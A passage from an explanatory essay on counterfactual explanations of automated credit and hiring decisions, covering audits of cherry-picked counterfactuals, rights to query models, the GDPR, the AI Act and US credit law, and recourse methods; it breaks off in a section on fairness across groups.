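The paper also tests whether an auditor could notice such choices. Its imaginary provider runs DiCE's random search with ten different seeds for each person in the Adult dataset, and secretly avoids counterfactuals that change sex, relationship or marital status. If the provider claims to report the counterfactual with the smallest Euclidean distance, an auditor with the full code can detect the avoidance by checking ten people. If it claims to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor finds nothing in the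 first ten people, but in the first hundred finds eight for whom a better counterfactual was available.

Auditors who do not know the random seeds have a harder task. In 25 of 100 comparisons, each averaged over 500 people, the search that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features than the unrestricted search. A provider could therefore blame chance for a counterfactual it had deliberately selected. An exact method would remove this excuse, because an auditor with white-box access could recompute the smallest distance and compare it with the provider's. But the provider could still try several distance functions in private and announce only the last.

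The paper recommends reproducible, standard procedures over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. A regulator could apply this by making lenders fix their distance function and search method before they decide any cases. This would prevent a lender from tailoring its explanation to one applicant, but the lender could still choose a distance function that treats a change of race or sex as a large change for everyone. The closest counterfactual would then rarely mention either attribute. A different fixed rule would serve contestation better. For example, lenders could be required to report what happens to the decision when each protected attribute changes, alone and in combination, which involves no distance function.

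### Letting the applicant ask

Such a rule would help with discrimination, but not with Behm's personality test or Yaojun's diet, because nobody could have listed those in advance. Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model. Behm could check whether he would have got an interview with a better test score, and then whether he would have got one if he were of a different race. The employer would have less opportunity to choose a harmless explanation, and Behm could use facts about himself that the employer does not know. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar, which they call what-if access.

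People may not know what to ask, though. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows every detail of their life but not which detail matters. A doctor can help by asking the right questions. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could do the same for people who want to contest a decision. A case worker who had seen earlier challenges might suggest that Behm test the personality score first. Huang and Grote leave open how much a society should pay for case workers.

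*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that firms worried about intellectual property and about people gaming their models are unlikely to allow extensive exploration of them. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes making such access a right, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system, and could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision. For each query, the person would see a score, a confidence interval and a percentile ranking.

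Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring model rejects with a score of 0.42, when she needed 0.60.

| What Maria changes | Score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year, from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name, from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| Experience, from "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| Listed technologies, from older to newer ones | 0.69 |

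A change of 20 years is large under most distance functions, so a search for the closest counterfactual could easily miss the result most useful to her. The new name does not produce a valid counterfactual, since 0.58 is still a rejection, but a rise of 0.16 from a change of name needs explaining. The last row is weaker evidence, because newer technologies may involve different skills that the job needs.

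Stewart would let Maria appeal if any change reversed the decision or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. She could also appeal if she was near the threshold and a change caused a smaller shift, or if three or more changes had effects that fitted a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the differences to an independent adjudicator. As under Huang and Grote's triggering standard, these results would not reverse the decision automatically.

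To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who did not obtain it succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference. Stewart warns that the contrast almost certainly reflects which cases people bring, since lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. The coding may also exaggerate the contrast. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with good cases are more likely to be able to make such claims. The figures therefore do not show how often a right to test the model would change an outcome.

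Testing every combination of five yes-or-no attributes takes 31 queries, and testing every combination of six takes 63, so fifty queries are enough for five attributes but not six. Stewart expects a standard set of 10 to 15 queries to cover the usual protected characteristics, leaving the rest for people to test their own suspicions. The standard set would run automatically on request and produce a report in plain language, and publicly funded testers would help with harder cases. Stewart concedes that some expertise would still be needed, though less than without these measures.

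Each answer also reveals something about the model. Stewart's argument that 50 queries cannot reconstruct the decision boundary of a system with many features is plausible for a complicated model, but not for the simple ones that many lenders use. The example applicant already knows that the original record scores 14. Three queries that separately raise income, debt and years by one unit give scores of 15, 12 and 16, which reveals the lender's whole formula. A scorecard with 12 features and five ranges for each would take 48 queries if the applicant knew where the ranges began and ended.

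The lender could protect its formula by returning only "approved" or "refused", but this would make discrimination harder to find. If the formula again gives the other group 3 extra points, an applicant who changes only the group sees the score rise from 14 to 17 and learns that group matters. An applicant who sees only the decisions gets two refusals and doesn't learn this unless they also try an income between 38 and 40. Most of the information that helps people contest a decision also helps a competitor copy the model.

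Answering queries can also threaten privacy by exposing sensitive information, and it can expose the model. Huang and Grote note that techniques to prevent this work only if the number of queries is limited, although more queries would give people a better chance of finding what they need. They also worry that applicants who understand the model will manipulate their data to get approved, and that people who are already privileged will be best able to do this.

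An organisation that knows which changes people usually test could also cheat by making its test system ignore them while its live system continues to discriminate. Stewart compares this to cheating in car emissions tests. He suggests unannounced audits that test unusual changes, compulsory records of any difference between the test and live systems, and penalties for treating test queries differently.

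## Does the law ask for the closest counterfactual?

EU data protection law, the EU's AI Act and US credit law all give a refused applicant some right to an explanation, but none mentions a closest counterfactual or a distance function. A close counterfactual can supply part of what each law requires, and the rest has little to do with distance.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The Court of Justice set out the relevant provisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), now the leading judgment on explaining automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or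 national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human step in, to give their view, and to contest the decision.

Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. Neither article mentions explaining an individual decision. Only Recital 71 does, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves.

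Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The European Parliament had proposed including one in the articles, but the final text left it out. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give notice about automated decisions before making them, so the notice cannot explain a particular decision. Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of those notices, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that it too covers only a general overview of the system. They also found no explicit link between the right to information and the right to contest.

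On this reading, counterfactuals would "meet and exceed" the GDPR's requirements. A short if-then statement is easy to understand, concerns the person's own case, and reveals little about the model or about other people. Wachter and colleagues recommended that organisations give counterfactuals to anyone who asks, including people who received favourable decisions and people whose decisions involved some human judgement.

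Wachter and colleagues cited guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, as support for their view, but others read the guidelines differently. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, the Working Party had concluded that the GDPR requires at least explanations of specific decisions.

### The phone contract that cost €10 a month

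The case that settled the matter began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The company argued that trade secrecy protected everything else.

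A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. With these, CK could have worked out any counterfactual herself, including the closest one by whatever measure she preferred. To let her check the information, the expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

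The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, even if the model is complicated.

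This overturns the main part of Wachter and colleagues' reading. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article. It also held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which is the link Wachter and colleagues had found missing. They were right, however, that an organisation can explain a decision without disclosing its whole algorithm.

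The judgment also limits the use of trade secrecy. An organisation that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

### Does "a variation" mean the smallest one?

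Counterfactuals come up in one paragraph of the judgment. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have changed the result. In its press summary, the Court of Justice wrote instead that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

The Court's phrase "a variation" does not imply the smallest one, and the Court gave no measure for comparing variations by size. It offered the remark as one possibility for the Vienna court to consider, and left it out of the formal ruling at the end of the judgment, which refers only to procedure and principles.

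The phrase "the extent to which" is ambiguous. It could mean how far the result moves when the data change. On that reading, the example lender could tell the refused applicant, who has an income of £30,000 and scored 14 of the 25 points needed, "With an income of £35,000, you would have scored 19." The score is different, but this is not a valid counterfactual because 19 is still a refusal.

The phrase could also mean how much the data would have had to change. "Income 50" would then be a poor answer because it overstates the rise the applicant needed. The lender could instead report that an income of 41, a debt of 4.5 or 7.5 years in the job would each have been enough. Each figure reflects the smallest sufficient change to that feature alone, and the lender can find it without comparing pounds with years. So even this more demanding reading doesn't require a distance function or a search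 for the closest counterfactual across all features.

A counterfactual also leaves out some of what the judgment requires, because the applicant must be able to understand which data the lender used. "Income 38, debt 7" reveals two of the three features, while the closest counterfactual, "income 41", reveals only one. A lender that sends either one would do well to add a list of the data it used. A lender with a rule this simple could also describe it in a sentence, from which the applicant could work out every counterfactual. A large neural network can't be described in a sentence, so a few counterfactuals are more useful there.

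The words "actually applied" matter more than closeness. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was useless to CK because it did not match the assessment behind the refusal, and the Court held that the company must explain how it arrived at that assessment. A counterfactual must be valid for the model that made the decision, so a lender that has since updated its model cannot rely on the new one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell anticipated this problem and suggested either computing counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keeping a copy of the old model.

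On the judgment's wording, the lender probably does not have to disclose its distance function. The duty covers the procedure that leads from a person's data to a result such as a credit profile. The distance function is used later, when software chooses which counterfactual to report. A lender could therefore try several distance functions without disclosing this, unless a court extended the duty to how organisations choose their explanations. A data protection authority has more power than the applicant, because Article 58 lets it obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. That could include the white-box access that an exact method requires.

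Applicants have a separate right to see their data. The Court of Justice pointed out that the right to check personal data for mistakes comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their data, and not from the right to an explanation. An applicant whose debt is recorded incorrectly can therefore ask for the file even if the counterfactual doesn't mention debt. This supports Freiesleben and colleagues' argument that people in the EU already have legal rights to some of the evidence they need to contest a decision. Stewart's proposed right to test the model would go further.

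The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package of changes to digital law. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments after the AI part of the package became law in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a second right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes credit scoring and employment screening, as the business federation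 FEDIL notes. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It therefore matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a model's score.

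It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on a literal reading the right has existed since August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers who wanted to delay the right would have postponed it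 too. The applicant seems to have the better textual argument, but a court would have to decide.

A counterfactual would meet only part of this duty. "Income 38, debt 7" shows the applicant that income and debt were elements of the decision. It doesn't show whether the loan officer could have overruled the score or whether anyone looked at it critically, which an explanation of the system's role would presumably cover. The closest counterfactual has the same gap, and it also leaves out debt, which lowered the applicant's score by 20 points and must surely count as a main element.

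Idle changes would do more harm than extra distance, because the applicant would mistake a feature that played no part in the decision for one of its main elements. An irreducible counterfactual prevents this mistake, however far it is from the applicant's case. Article 86 does not require the organisation to disclose a distance function or to explain how it chose the elements it reports.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

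US law has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. As *The Hidden Assumptions* explains, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send a notice stating its specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a list of key factors. Notices usually give at most four reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" or "no credit file". The lender must disclose the actual reasons and may not omit any principal one. These were the rules in 2019, and Stewart still treated the duties under both Acts as existing law in March 2026.

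Neither the Acts nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely. The official commentary from 1985 suggests two ways to find one, and both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The first uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the example lender has the following averages.

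| | Income points | Debt points | Job points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | −20 | 4 | 14 |
| Average of those who just passed | 33 | −12 | 4 | 25 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 3 | **8** | 0 | 11 |
| Average of all applicants | 42 | −16 | 6 | 32 |
| Applicant's shortfall | **12** | 4 | 2 | 18 |

The main reason is debt under the first method and income under the second. Neither method involves searching for the change that would reverse the decision. The lender also doesn't need a distance function, because it compares the factors in points. Comparing points works for a scorecard, but a neural network may not give each factor a separate number of points.

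A notice based on the closest counterfactual could break the US rule, under which the lender may not leave out a principal reason. "Income 41" leaves out debt, which the first method ranks as the main reason. "Income 38, debt 7" is farther away but would do better because it includes both. That is a coincidence of this example, since a generator does not choose features by how much they counted against the applicant. An idle change would again be worse than extra distance, because the notice would then include something that was not an actual reason.

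In another respect, a counterfactual gives the applicant more than the rule requires. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. It must give its reasons, but it does not have to describe the method or measure it used to select them.

### Two different questions

Some scholars have suggested that counterfactuals would serve the purpose of US notices well. Congress wanted rejected applicants to learn where their credit standing was weak, and a counterfactual can teach them that. In *The Hidden Assumptions*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue instead that principal reasons and counterfactuals "serve fundamentally different goals", and that lenders and researchers rarely notice that they are choosing between the two.

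A principal reason justifies a decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant, who deserves to know it even if they can do nothing about it. A counterfactual is closer to advice on how to get a different result. The two often differ, because the factor that counted most can be harder to change than a lesser one. Someone refused a loan mainly because of a past bankruptcy might have got it with a slightly higher income. The closest counterfactual would mention only the income, so the applicant might never learn that the bankruptcy was the main reason for the refusal.

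This view fits the US rule well, since both official methods identify an applicant's largest shortfalls, not the nearest approval. It fits EU law less neatly, because the Court of Justice asks for an account of the procedure and principles, which is nearer to a justification. But the Court also accepts that describing how a variation in the data would have changed the result may be a good way to give that account. A lender can answer both questions in two sentences: "Compared with people we only just approve, your debt counted most against you. With the same debt, an income of £41,000 would have been enough."

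## Does someone seeking a different future decision need the closest counterfactual?

A refused applicant who accepts the decision and plans to apply again can treat a counterfactual as a target. If the target is farther away than necessary, the applicant does extra work, which is presumably why Freiesleben and colleagues think maximal closeness matters more for recourse than for contesting a decision.

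For the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job, about a quarter of the distance to "income 42, debt 9" (0.35 out of 1.45) comes from an unnecessary debt repayment and £1,000 of unnecessary income. Both changes in "income 38, debt 7" are needed, but it is still 41% farther away than "income 41". If distance measured effort, the applicant would have good reason to want the closest counterfactual.

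Undoing idle changes removes some of this waste without an exact method. The rest of the argument depends on whether distance measures effort and whether the advice still works when the applicant reapplies.

Philosophers who defend recourse do not base their case on how close the counterfactual is. Huang and Grote describe two accounts. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano hold that people can plan their lives only if they can reliably work out how to avoid an unfavourable decision, which requires advice that works. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien hold that recourse is valuable because it gives people real options. This requires more than one piece of advice, and the advice must be something people can act on and varied enough to suit those with different amounts of time and money.

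### Distance and effort

The example lender's distance function divides each change by the typical spread of that feature among applicants. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object in *The Hidden Assumptions* that this spread has nothing to do with how hard a change is for a particular person. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count the same as a year in the job, while in a competitor's data it might take $10,000. For the example lender, £5,000 and one year each count as 0.5. At a lender whose applicants' incomes varied twice as much, a £5,000 raise would count half as much but be just as hard for the applicant to get.

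Suppose the applicant has £3,000 in savings that they could put towards the debt now, but would have to work about one more hour a week to earn an extra £1,000 a year.

| Counterfactual | Distance | Extra hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Income 41 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Income 38, debt 7 | 1.55 | 8 |
| Income 35, debt 7 | 1.25 | 5 |

The closest counterfactual is the most tiring of the three. An exact method that measured distance by the applicant's effort would have returned the last row, so minimising exactly can still be worthwhile. But here the applicant loses more from the wrong distance function (six hours a week) than from a careless search that happened to include the debt (three hours).

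Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan list four assumptions that people make when they treat a counterfactual as advice: that each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action, that the training data alone can put all features on one scale, that the advice has no bearing on the rest of the person's life, and that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.

The first assumption fails even for advice as simple as "earn more". If the applicant changes employer, the years in the job drop to 0 and an income of 41 is no longer enough. If the applicant stays and gets a raise of £2,000 a year, then after three years the income is 36, the years in the job are 5, and the score is 36 − 20 + 10 = 26, so the lender approves. That point is 2.1 away, nearly twice as far as "income 41", yet the applicant only has to stay in the same job. Staying is useless advice for someone who needs the loan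 this year, and the distance function doesn't account for that either.

People have goals besides getting a loan, and someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one to satisfy a lender. Extra income also has other uses, so a person who earns £1,000 more than the lender requires has hardly wasted the effort. An unnecessary debt repayment at least saves interest. The optimality gap therefore overstates the burden of extra distance in a feature that the person wants to improve anyway.

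The last assumption is a problem when a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, because an applicant who stays in the job too long then loses the approval. Lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may not help someone who would accept only a cheap one.

In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) propose a distance that accounts for how features vary together. They treat the person and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same population, which keeps the counterfactual among combinations of features that occur in reality. This addresses unrealistic advice, but the distance doesn't measure how much effort a change would take, because its scale comes entirely from the data.

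### Asking people what they would rather do

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues asked 41 people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan. In a first interview, each person chose between two ways of getting the loan in 25 cases. The researchers used these choices to estimate weights for how much each person minded changing their income, credit score, employment, education or loan amount. In a second interview, each person faced 15 new cases and chose between an option with a low ordinary distance and one with a lower distance under their own weights. People chose the second kind of option 80.2% of the time.

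In a pilot with 20 other people, the researchers weighted each change by their own guess of how difficult it would be, using the same weights for everyone. Participants chose the option with the lower weighted distance only 36% of the time, so the ordinary distance predicted their choices better. One participant would rather have changed the type of employer than borrowed less, the opposite of what the weights implied.

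Many people also ruled out options that exceeded certain limits. One rejected any option that required a credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of punctual payments. Another could not see their income rising by more than 20% without a change of job. With that income limit, the example applicant could not use "income 41" (a 37% rise) or "income 38, debt 7" (a 27% rise), but could manage "income 35, debt 7".

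The choices were imaginary, and the researchers recruited many participants through student mailing lists and personal contacts. They also picked pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so the 80% does not measure how often the closest counterfactual would disappoint people in general. Still, the finding is consistent with a 2024 study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, which Choudhury and colleagues cite. In that study, people's willingness to accept advice did not correlate with its distance or the number of changes it required.

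A lender could learn how hard each change would be for an applicant by asking about their health, family and plans, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that this would invade people's privacy to support their autonomy. The lender could instead send several close counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. An applicant given "income 41", "income 35, debt 7" and "debt 4.5" could choose among them without telling the lender about their savings.

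### From the nearest point to the cheapest action

Features also affect one another. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) propose looking for the action that requires the least effort, taking its consequences into account, instead of the nearest counterfactual. This requires a causal model, which gives an equation for each feature in terms of the features that influence it, plus a term for everything else about the person.

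In their example, a bank lends if salary + 5 × savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has only $200,000 by this formula. The nearest counterfactual raises the savings to $30,000. However, people in this example save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + u,

where u covers everything else that affects this person's savings. To predict what a salary of $85,000 would do, one takes three steps.

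1. Work out u from the present facts: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The formula now gives 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the bank lends. The applicant is now farther from the starting point than the nearest counterfactual is, because both features have changed, but had to act only on the salary. Karimi and colleagues measure each deliberate change as a fraction of the feature's range, and by that measure the raise is about half as large as adding $5,000 to the savings.

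In general, they look for

min over actions A of cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x),

where x is the person's data, h the model's decision, and x_A the person's data after the action and all its effects. They prove that if the causal model is right, the cheapest action never costs more than an action read off the nearest counterfactual. They also show that advice of the second kind is sure to work only when the features a person acts on do not influence any others. For example, a counterfactual might recommend growing rice at a higher altitude, but 100 metres of altitude can lower the temperature by 1°C, and the yield may then not improve.

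Some features can also change even though people can't change them directly. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise after they save more. A method that searches for the nearest point must either treat the score as freely adjustable or hold it fixed, and both are wrong.

Karimi and colleagues tried the method on 50 people whom a model had classed as risky in a German credit dataset. Actions based on nearest counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than the easiest actions with one type of model, and 65% more with another. The nearest counterfactual would have had one 32-year-old man wait six years. His easiest action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also have shortened the loan. These percentages depend on a cost function that counts waiting as effort, and on causal equations that the researchers fitted to the data with simple regressions. The extra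 effort comes from searching for the nearest counterfactual instead of the easiest action, so a more exact search for the nearest counterfactual would not have reduced it.

Exactness still matters, because finding the action that takes the least effort is an optimisation problem, and a heuristic can miss the best answer. Karimi and colleagues solved their examples with an extension of the exact method MACE. Getting a causal model is harder. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that learning one from data usually means assuming that no unrecorded factor influences several features at once, which can be unrealistic. A lender without a reliable causal model can at least warn applicants which features they should not allow to worsen.

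### Advice that survives a new model

The closest counterfactual lies on or next to the decision boundary, so it leaves almost no margin for error. If the lender raises its threshold by one point, or an applicant who aimed for £41,000 earns only £40,500, the lender will refuse again.

Suppose the lender may raise the threshold to 27. It may also switch to another model that fits its past data equally well. That model calculates the score as income − 3 × debt + 2 × years and requires 20 points for approval.

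| Counterfactual | Distance | Score today (25 needed) | Approved at 27? | Score under the other model (20 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 41 | 1.1 | 25 | No | 15 |
| Income 31, debt 5 | 1.35 | 25 | No | 20 |
| Income 44 | 1.4 | 28 | Yes | 18 |
| Income 37, debt 7 | 1.45 | 27 | Yes | 20 |
| Income 38, debt 7 | 1.55 | 28 | Yes | 21 |

"Income 37, debt 7" is the closest counterfactual that survives either change. Requiring this robustness increases the distance by 32% compared with "income 41". "Income 38, debt 7" is 41% farther away than "income 41", but only 7% farther away than the closest robust counterfactual.

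The heuristic returned it by luck. "Income 31, debt 5" is also farther away than "income 41" and still fails if the threshold rises. Extra distance protects the applicant only if it leads away from the boundary, in a direction that is likely to count in the applicant's favor under the next model too. An applicant who wants protection would therefore do better with a search designed for robustness than with a careless search for the closest counterfactual.

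Kinjo (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, tested such a search. Model multiplicity means that several models predict about equally well. Kinjo's evolutionary search looks for changes within a set distance that raise the predictions of several models at once. With artificial data, Kinjo knew the true formula for the outcome and could check whether the recommended changes would improve it. The table compares the search with two methods that each used one model.

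| | Average distance | Changes that truly improved the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth formula** | | |
| Wachter-style search | 3.00 | 100% |
| DiCE | 3.00 | 96% |
| Kinjo's search, three models | 2.90 | 100% |
| **Irregular formula** | | |
| Wachter-style search | 2.61 | 64% |
| DiCE | 2.97 | 63% |
| Kinjo's search, three models | 2.78 | 96% |

On the irregular formula, going 7% farther than the Wachter-style search made the results much more reliable, and on the smooth one Kinjo's search needed no extra distance. But every method searched for the largest increase in the predicted outcome within a distance of 3, not the smallest sufficient change, so these figures do not measure how much farther a robust counterfactual lies than the closest one. Using several models was also not always necessary, since a search on one neural network improved the true outcome every time on the irregular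 formula, at a distance of 3.02.

Kinjo also used a survey of 500 Japanese high-school students to look for kinds of support that might improve their academic results. The changes found by searching on three models were an average distance of 2.65 from a student's present situation, compared with 0.68 and 1.84 for the two shortest single-model searches. All three models predicted an improvement from the changes found by the three-model search, but Kinjo did not report whether the shorter changes would also have satisfied the other models, so it is unclear whether the extra distance was necessary. According to Kinjo, Leofante and colleagues developed exact methods for finding a robust counterfactual that is valid for several neural networks at once.

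### When the advice changes the model

A lender's advice can cause its next model to differ. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree in software engineering or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would be valid to tell a rejected applicant to do either. But a degree teaches people to program, while activity on GitHub is only a result of being keen on programming, and tools can generate it automatically. If many applicants use these tools, the activity stops indicating skill. The company then retrains its model, the new model ignores GitHub, and people who followed the advice to be more active there are rejected again.

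Searching for the closest or easiest change does not protect against this. Faking activity takes almost no effort, so if the cost function measures effort accurately, an exact method would recommend faking more reliably than a heuristic would.

König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data. Each setting had one feature that caused the outcome and one that resulted from it. Ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse both identify an easy way to change the model's decision. The third method, improvement-focused causal recourse, identifies the easiest action that is likely to make the person actually qualified. The researchers then retrained each model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for people who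 had followed either of the first two kinds of advice dropped by nearly 80%. The rate for people who had followed the third kind did not change in any setting.

The researchers made the non-causal feature easier to change to bring out the contrast, so the 80% illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it occurs. They also prove that advice to change a true cause can fail. In one constructed example, people who take a degree on the model's advice work less independently, on average, than those who already had one. Once they make up 20% of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with their profile, including people who had the degree all along.

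A legal remedy would require no new search method. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan report that Wachter and colleagues argued the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the lender had to honour "income 41" whatever model it used later, the applicant could safely aim for the boundary. The lender would bear the risk and would have a reason to avoid recommending changes that people can fake.

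### Closest against plausible

Many heuristic generators produce counterfactuals that are more realistic but more distant. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether realism helps people learn how a system works. Participants played an online game in which they ran a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined whether the aliens multiplied or died off. After every second round, the game showed them what they could have fed the aliens for a better result.

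Half of the players saw the closest counterfactual, and the other half saw a "plausible" one, which had to be an example from the tree's training data and so usually involved a larger change. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for reasons such as inattention. They expected plausible counterfactuals to work better, but players who saw the closest ones had significantly more aliens in the last two rounds, although the groups did not differ significantly over the whole game. The groups also did not differ in how useful they found the explanations or in how well they could say which plants mattered.

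Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change is easier to take in, and that realism meant nothing to people who knew nothing about alien diets. Loan applicants know something about incomes and debts, so a strange combination might confuse or annoy them, which it could not do in the game. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), which introduces the game, also reports that beginners gained nothing from the plausibility requirement. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a realistic decision. Choudhury and colleagues' later study measured what people prefer, not what they learn.

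The experiment also does not show that people need the exact minimum change. Both groups saw the smallest change their own rule allowed, and the rules produced noticeably different changes. A player shown a change one leaf larger than the minimum might have learned just as much.

### Proving that nothing would help

Some applicants cannot get the loan whatever they do. Suppose the applicant cannot reduce the debt this year, cannot earn more than 38, and will have 3 years in the job by the end of the year. The best possible score is 38 − 20 + 6 = 24, so this person has no recourse within the year. A single calculation proves this for a weighted sum. For any model in which each feature can help only by moving in a known direction, one query at the best reachable point shows whether the applicant has any recourse.

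For other models, proving that no change would help requires a complete search. A heuristic generator that returns nothing may have missed a valid counterfactual, as Feature Tweaking did in most of the breast cancer cases. A lender that took such failures as proof would wrongly tell many people to give up.

Ustun and colleagues' Actionable Recourse, a method for linear models, was an early attempt to search only among changes that a person can make. Karimi and colleagues describe it as minimising a cost function over feasible changes, which exclude changes such as becoming younger. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) classifies the method as an integer linear programme. If a solver for such a programme runs to the end, it either returns the feasible change that minimises the cost function or proves that no feasible change exists.

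*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) cites a later method by Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues that verifies recourse with reachable sets. A reachable set contains every combination of features that a person could reach. If the applicant's income can be any whole number from 30 to 38, the debt is fixed, and the years in the job are 2 or 3, the set has 18 members. Someone with only black-box access can query all 18, and if the model refuses every one, this proves that the applicant has no recourse. Ten features that can each take ten values would give ten billion combinations, so checking them would require a shortcut or access to the model's internals.

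Checking whether a person has recourse does not require a distance function. A complete search can stop at the first valid counterfactual it finds, at any distance, because any one shows that the person has recourse. A proof that the person has no recourse depends on the list of feasible changes. If the programmer assumed that the applicant could not take a second job, but the applicant can, the proof does not apply to them.

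### Comparing the burden on groups

Researchers and auditors also use counterfactuals to compare groups. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, give a common definition of fairness in recourse:

|average distance for refused members of group A − average distance for refused members of group B| ≤ τ,

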